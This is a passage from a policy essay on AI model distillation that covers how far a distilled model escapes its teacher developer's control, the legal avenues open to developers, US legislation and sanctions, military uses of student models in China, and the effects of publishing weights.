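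Developers can therefore mainly hope to make distillation slower and more expensive. The extra expense alone may not deter a large company. If a defence forced a distiller to buy twice as many answers, the earlier estimate of up to $5 million for 100 billion tokens would rise to up to $10 million, which is still little compared with the cost of training a leading model. Delay may matter more. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If its developer relies on distillation, a defence that delayed each round of collection by a month could widen that gap by about a third.

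## Does a distilled model free its owner from the original developer?

Defences make distillation slower and more expensive, but some distillers will still end up with a working student. A short argument suggests that this puts them beyond the control of the teacher's developer:

1. Whoever holds a model's weights decides what the model does and for whom.
2. A distiller holds the student's weights.
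3. The teacher's developer therefore has no direct control over anything the student can do.

The conclusion follows, and both premises are usually true, but the conclusion applies only to what the student can do. A company that distilled a good programming assistant no longer needs Anthropic for programming. If it also wants help with research, and its student is bad at that, it has to go back to Claude and either accept Anthropic's terms or evade them.

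### Holding weights and running a model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it, remove its refusals or give it any task without technical permission from anyone else. But running a large model takes many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the weights would fill the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 1.4 terabytes in total. A holder without enough chips has to rent them, and the owner of the data centre can then switch the model off.

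Occasionally the company hosting a distilled model also developed its alleged teacher. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington national security think tank, American agencies allege that MiniMax distilled Gemini models, and Google offers MiniMax's models on its cloud service. Google could stop offering those models at any time, and its customers would have to use them through another provider. MiniMax, and anyone else with a copy of the weights, could still run them elsewhere.

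Dispositions that the student has inherited unnoticed can also weaken its owner's control, but they give none of it to the teacher's developer.

A distiller does not always hold the student's weights, either. CNAS mentions that OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions. These versions stay on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI can withdraw them. To become independent, a distiller has to train a model whose weights it already has.

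### A customer, a distiller, a downloader and a thief

The table compares four parties that can use a developer's work, and what the developer can still do about each:

| Can the developer | Customer with output access | Distiller | User of an open-weight model | Thief of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut it off? | Yes, by closing the account | From the teacher, with difficulty; from the student, no | No, once it has the weights | No |
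| watch its use? | Yes, unless a cloud company handles the requests | Only its requests to the teacher | No | No |
| change the model? | Yes, for all customers at once | The teacher only | No, but it can offer a new version | No |
| enforce its policy? | Yes, with filters and bans | Over the student, only through courts or governments | Only through the courts, if the licence sets conditions | Only through courts or the police |
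| withhold later improvements? | Yes | Yes, if it can keep the distiller out | Yes, by keeping the next model closed | Yes, unless the thief gets in again |

A distilled model only partly frees its owner from the original developer, because the distiller owns the student model but is still a customer for the teacher. Even as a customer, it is hard for the developer to cut off. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales, and that one large relay service lists a "ban cost" for closed accounts among its normal operating expenses.

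Developers do not have full control over honest customers either. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies that built the models, so Anthropic may see little of what that customer does.

A distiller has much the same freedom as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though the downloader has permission. Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that Anysphere acknowledged this only after outside developers noticed Kimi's name in the service's responses. An Anysphere employee then said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model. Even if Moonshot had objected, it could not have withdrawn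 Kimi from Anysphere.

Someone who steals a model's weights is better off than a distiller because they have the original model, including every ability the developer's filters normally hide. American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights for this reason. Distillation gets around those protections, as CNAS points out, but it does not provide the original model.

### What the distiller still lacks

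A distiller still needs a base model and the computing power to train and run the student. It can download the base model, and the publisher cannot take it back. CNAS argues that distillation saves Chinese developers some of their limited computing power, because American data centres generate the training data. But it also argues that export controls on chips limit how much of this data Chinese developers can train on and how widely they can deploy the resulting models.

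These shortages make a distiller dependent on others, though mostly not on the teacher's developer. A Chinese company short of chips depends on chipmakers and on American export rules. Anthropic can support those rules, but it can't decide which student models run on the chips that reach China.

A distilled model's owner still depends on the original developer for abilities that the student failed to learn, at least until somebody else sells them or the owner develops them independently. The student may lack the teacher's factual knowledge or do badly on long tasks, and it had little chance to learn anything the teacher's filters blocked.

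The owner of a distilled model can also remain dependent on the original developer for improvements. The student learns from the teacher as it was when the distiller collected the answers, so it does not improve when the developer releases a better model. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that this limitation matters to distillers. It would have had less reason to hurry if the answers it already had were good enough.

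Some Chinese researchers worry about this dependence too. The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that trained a Qwen model on o1's answers warned that distillers could end up waiting for other developers' breakthroughs. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University whom CNAS quotes, wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a stronger claim in a post on X, which TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to 'Steal American AI'* reports. He warned of "fragile foundations" and tied the warning to improving methods of detection, which combines a point about the future supply of answers with one about the quality of existing models. Better detection could cut off the answers that a developer was counting on for its next model, but it cannot make an existing model worse, because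 the weights stay the same. A distilled model may be unreliable for other reasons, but GLM-5.1 beat its alleged teacher on hacking tests that GLM-5.1's developer could not have prepared for.

Fudan University partly accepts the point about supply. It expects American restrictions to suddenly raise the cost of the last stages of training and temporarily leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data. It thinks the restrictions may force them to innovate more in the longer run. That is plausible, but a Chinese institution would want Washington to believe it.

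### Losing access does not undo the training

If Anthropic managed to block every Chinese account, every model already trained on Claude's answers would still work just as well. The distillers would also still have the answers and could use them to train a better base model next year.

CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability, others can distil it from that developer's model. A block on distillation therefore has to keep out nearly every distiller, because one that gets through can supply the rest, though each further copy may lose some of the ability. A distilled model may also help to build its successor. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training.

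The original developer has some control over how fast a distiller can keep improving its model, but none over the model and saved answers the distiller already has. Those answers become less useful as other models improve, because a dataset collected from an old Claude model has no examples of what only a newer one can do.

US Representative Pat Harrigan fears that China is content with this arrangement. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that rival countries may prefer to stay 6 to 12 months behind by distilling American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. If the American market then faltered, they could use the money they had saved to overtake it. Harrigan gave no basis for the percentage, and his theory fits badly with Chinese developers' large investments in research. Still, it shows that a distiller can choose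 to depend on its teacher and plan for the day when access ends.

### An illustration: what a delay is worth

Suppose a closed model goes on sale with a new ability to break into a certain kind of system. Its filters completely stop a criminal group from using this ability. After a delay, the group obtains a student with the same ability and no filters, and attacks ten systems a month. The table shows the number of successful attacks in the 24 months after the closed model's release. In one case, nobody repairs the vulnerable systems and every attack succeeds. In the other, defenders halve the share of systems that are vulnerable every four months.

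| Delay before the group has the student | Successful attacks, no repairs | Successful attacks, with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 57 |
| 3 months | 210 | 33 |
| 6 months | 180 | 20 |
| 12 months | 120 | 6 |

The last column is the total number of successful attacks from the end of the delay to month 24, where the number per month is 10 × 2<sup>−*t*/4</sup> at *t* months after the release.

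Without repairs, a six-month delay prevents a quarter of the attacks in the first two years. After the delay, the group attacks as often as it would have without one. With repairs, the same delay prevents about two thirds of the successful attacks. The value of the delay therefore depends mostly on what the defenders do during it. George Whitesides, who sponsors a bill on distillation with Harrigan, makes a case similar to Johnson's, saying that each month gained is a month "to build the safeguards this technology needs".

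All the numbers are invented, and real filters let some misuse through. A real student might also be worse than its teacher at such attacks. But a delay of a few months is realistic, since the best open-weight models in late 2026 were about three months behind closed models overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The group has to wait again when the next closed model brings a new ability, but it keeps everything it already has.

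### What could a developer claim in court?

A developer that can't control a student directly may try to sue its owner. The simplest claim is for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account with OpenAI or Anthropic agrees to terms that restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. But a contract normally binds only the people who made it. A company that trains on answers from a reseller's archive, or downloads a student that someone else has trained, may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Even if it did, an American judgment is hard to enforce in China, and courts usually award money for a broken contract rather than order the company to stop using the model.

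Copyright is a worse fit. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author, so probably nobody owns the copyright in text that Claude wrote by itself. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) summarises an article by Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University, who points out that copyright covers the wording of a text, whereas a distiller wants the model's abilities. Han concludes that the clauses against distillation in the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are practically unenforceable. That seems too strong, because a contract can forbid things that copyright allows.

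Trade-secret law protects weights well, but a distiller gets only the answers that the developer sells to the public. American law also lets people reverse-engineer a product they obtained honestly. The developer has a better case if the distiller lied to open accounts, or used jailbreaks to expose reasoning that the developer tried to keep secret.

Laws on fraud and computer access cover the accounts more directly. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Selling the credentials may also be a crime. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to the OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests that such cases are hard to pursue. A successful case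 could close a reseller or punish a distiller for how it gained access, but would not necessarily affect the student model.

The developer also has to prove that the student learned from its model's answers. According to Cheung, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. If so, that would be good evidence that the Chinese models were trained on American outputs, though not of how the Chinese developers got them.

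Fudan University notes that no clear precedent settles whether training on a competitor's answers infringes the competitor's intellectual property. A court that ruled against a distiller might order it to delete the student model. A company with offices and customers in the United States would have reason to obey, but the order would have little effect on copies that other people had already downloaded.

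### What has the US government done?

The most important proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that implementing it would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to pass the bill in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), so it had not become law by then.

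As introduced, the bill would have the State Department assess which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. It defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, by evading access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, such as many coordinated accounts asking about one skill. A government committee would have to vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to the foreign organisations on that list. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' American assets.

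Under the bill, breaking a developer's terms would count as an attack even without fraud. Any foreign organisation that carries out an attack would be an "entity of concern", wherever it is based. On a literal reading, a European university that trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers against OpenAI's terms could end up on the list. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, covers similar criticism. Critics consider terms of service a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that companies can change at will. They want the law to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names.

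The bill describes model weights and architectures as things attackers acquire through extraction. Ordinary distillation obtains neither, so the bill overstates how similar copying a model's behaviour is to stealing its weights. The required Entity List vote also seems to cover only attacks after the government's first assessment, which would exclude the campaigns the government has already alleged.

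In October, Harrigan and Whitesides introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance against distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing.

#### Sanctions and trade measures

Washington has acted against some of the accused companies, but on other grounds. Frontado (2026) reports in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* that the Trump administration designated Alibaba a Chinese military company in June 2026. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The proposed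 listing was based on DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026) in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*.

In July, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any of them on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Commerce Department did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with the chip buyer Megaspeed on 24 November. The reason was a risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

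Even listing a company for distillation might not stop the practice. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items, so an American company might still be free to answer a listed company's prompts. CNAS recommends closing this gap with another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, and with an emergency order from the president. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers and forbid American companies to serve the Chinese developers, then freeze the developers' assets if they kept distilling.

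Such measures could deprive a distiller of chips, customers and access to its next teacher, and the threat of them might deter others. But the distiller would still have the student's weights. The government, not the teacher's developer, would decide whether to impose the measures. Anthropic can ask for sanctions, but the DeepSeek case suggests that officials may put relations with Beijing first.

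### Didn't AI companies train on other people's work?

China's government defends distillation as a normal commercial practice. Han Shuo goes further, proposing that Beijing create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies objected. Han justifies this as a way to oppose AI hegemony and "malicious monopolies". Such a law would give distillers legal protection in China, but it would not oblige Anthropic to let them use its service.

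Critics also object that American AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are still suing several of them. Fudan University adds that American universities trained Alpaca and Vicuna on text from OpenAI's models and were not accused of stealing.

The objection is strong against the claim that learning from someone's text is theft in itself, but weaker against the complaint about fraudulent accounts. In June 2025, a California court hearing a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic separated the question of training from the question of how the books were obtained. It found that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use but let the claims over pirated copies go ahead, and Anthropic later settled. By the same reasoning, training on Claude's answers might be lawful even if lying to obtain them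 was not.

The more firmly AI developers argue in court that a model may learn from any text it can lawfully read, the harder it becomes for them to explain why text from their own models should be an exception. They can still point out that their customers agreed to a contract, which most readers of a book did not. A distilled model may also compete more directly with the original model than a chatbot competes with a novel.

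### Who directs the student next?

A student's owner may be free of the teacher's developer but still have to obey a government. CNAS notes that Chinese law requires all organisations to cooperate with the security services. So although Anthropic can refuse to sell Claude to a foreign police force or army, a Chinese company with a comparable student may not be able to refuse its own government.

Chinese researchers have already used American models' outputs for purposes that the developers restrict or would be unlikely to approve. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and describes several cases:

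| Who | Teacher | What the student is for |
|---|---|---|
| A military unit, possibly in the Rocket Force | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarising computer code |
| Xidian University, with a police counterterrorism laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Better reasoning in a smaller model |
| North University of China, which has roots in the arms industry | Claude | Classifying text, with proposed uses in monitoring and moderating social media |

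In the military unit's tests, the student's summaries were as accurate, complete and concise as the teacher's. The Xidian team had its teacher write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. OpenAI's current policies forbid national-security and intelligence uses without its approval, but the company cannot enforce them on a student running on someone else's computers.

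These are small models with narrow skills, and summarising code is routine office work, even in an army. Cheung adds that Chinese papers typically appear one or two years after the work, so they may understate what is possible now. Still, the cases show that a user the developer would refuse to serve can keep and control its own student model.

State use of the well-known Chinese models is better documented, but its link to American teacher models is less certain. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. CNAS cites reporting that a Chinese company has worked on a DeepSeek-based system with Unit 61716, which conducts psychological warfare against Taiwan. Nobody has shown how much of that system's ability came from the outputs of American models. State-owned companies also distil models to run inside street cameras that pick out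 faces in crowds, but Cheung thinks most of the teacher models in this kind of work are Chinese. Some of those may have been distilled from American models. SCSP cautions that its diagram of the path from an American API to a state system shows a general mechanism, not a chain it has traced for every model.

### Publishing the weights

A distiller that keeps its student's weights secret has the powers that the teacher's developer had before. It can sell answers, watch its customers and cut them off. Others can distill its student in turn. Many Chinese developers publish their weights instead, and so lose control of their models as well. Moonshot cannot fix or recall the copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded. The Chinese government could order the company to stop distributing the model, but could not retrieve copies from computers in other countries.

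Publishing a model also gives it many more owners. According to Fudan University, by the spring of 2026 people had made more than 113,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. Most developers who built on Qwen have probably never dealt with the American companies whose outputs Alibaba allegedly used, so those companies would have little basis for a contract claim against them. These developers may not know whether their base model was trained on Claude's outputs.

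Anthropic warned in February that if distillers publish their models, dangerous abilities will spread "beyond any single government's control". The warning is right about abilities the student has actually learned, whatever their source, and it applies equally to open-weight models that were not distilled from closed ones. The distiller decides whether to publish but cannot take that decision back. Afterward, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can decide what the student does.
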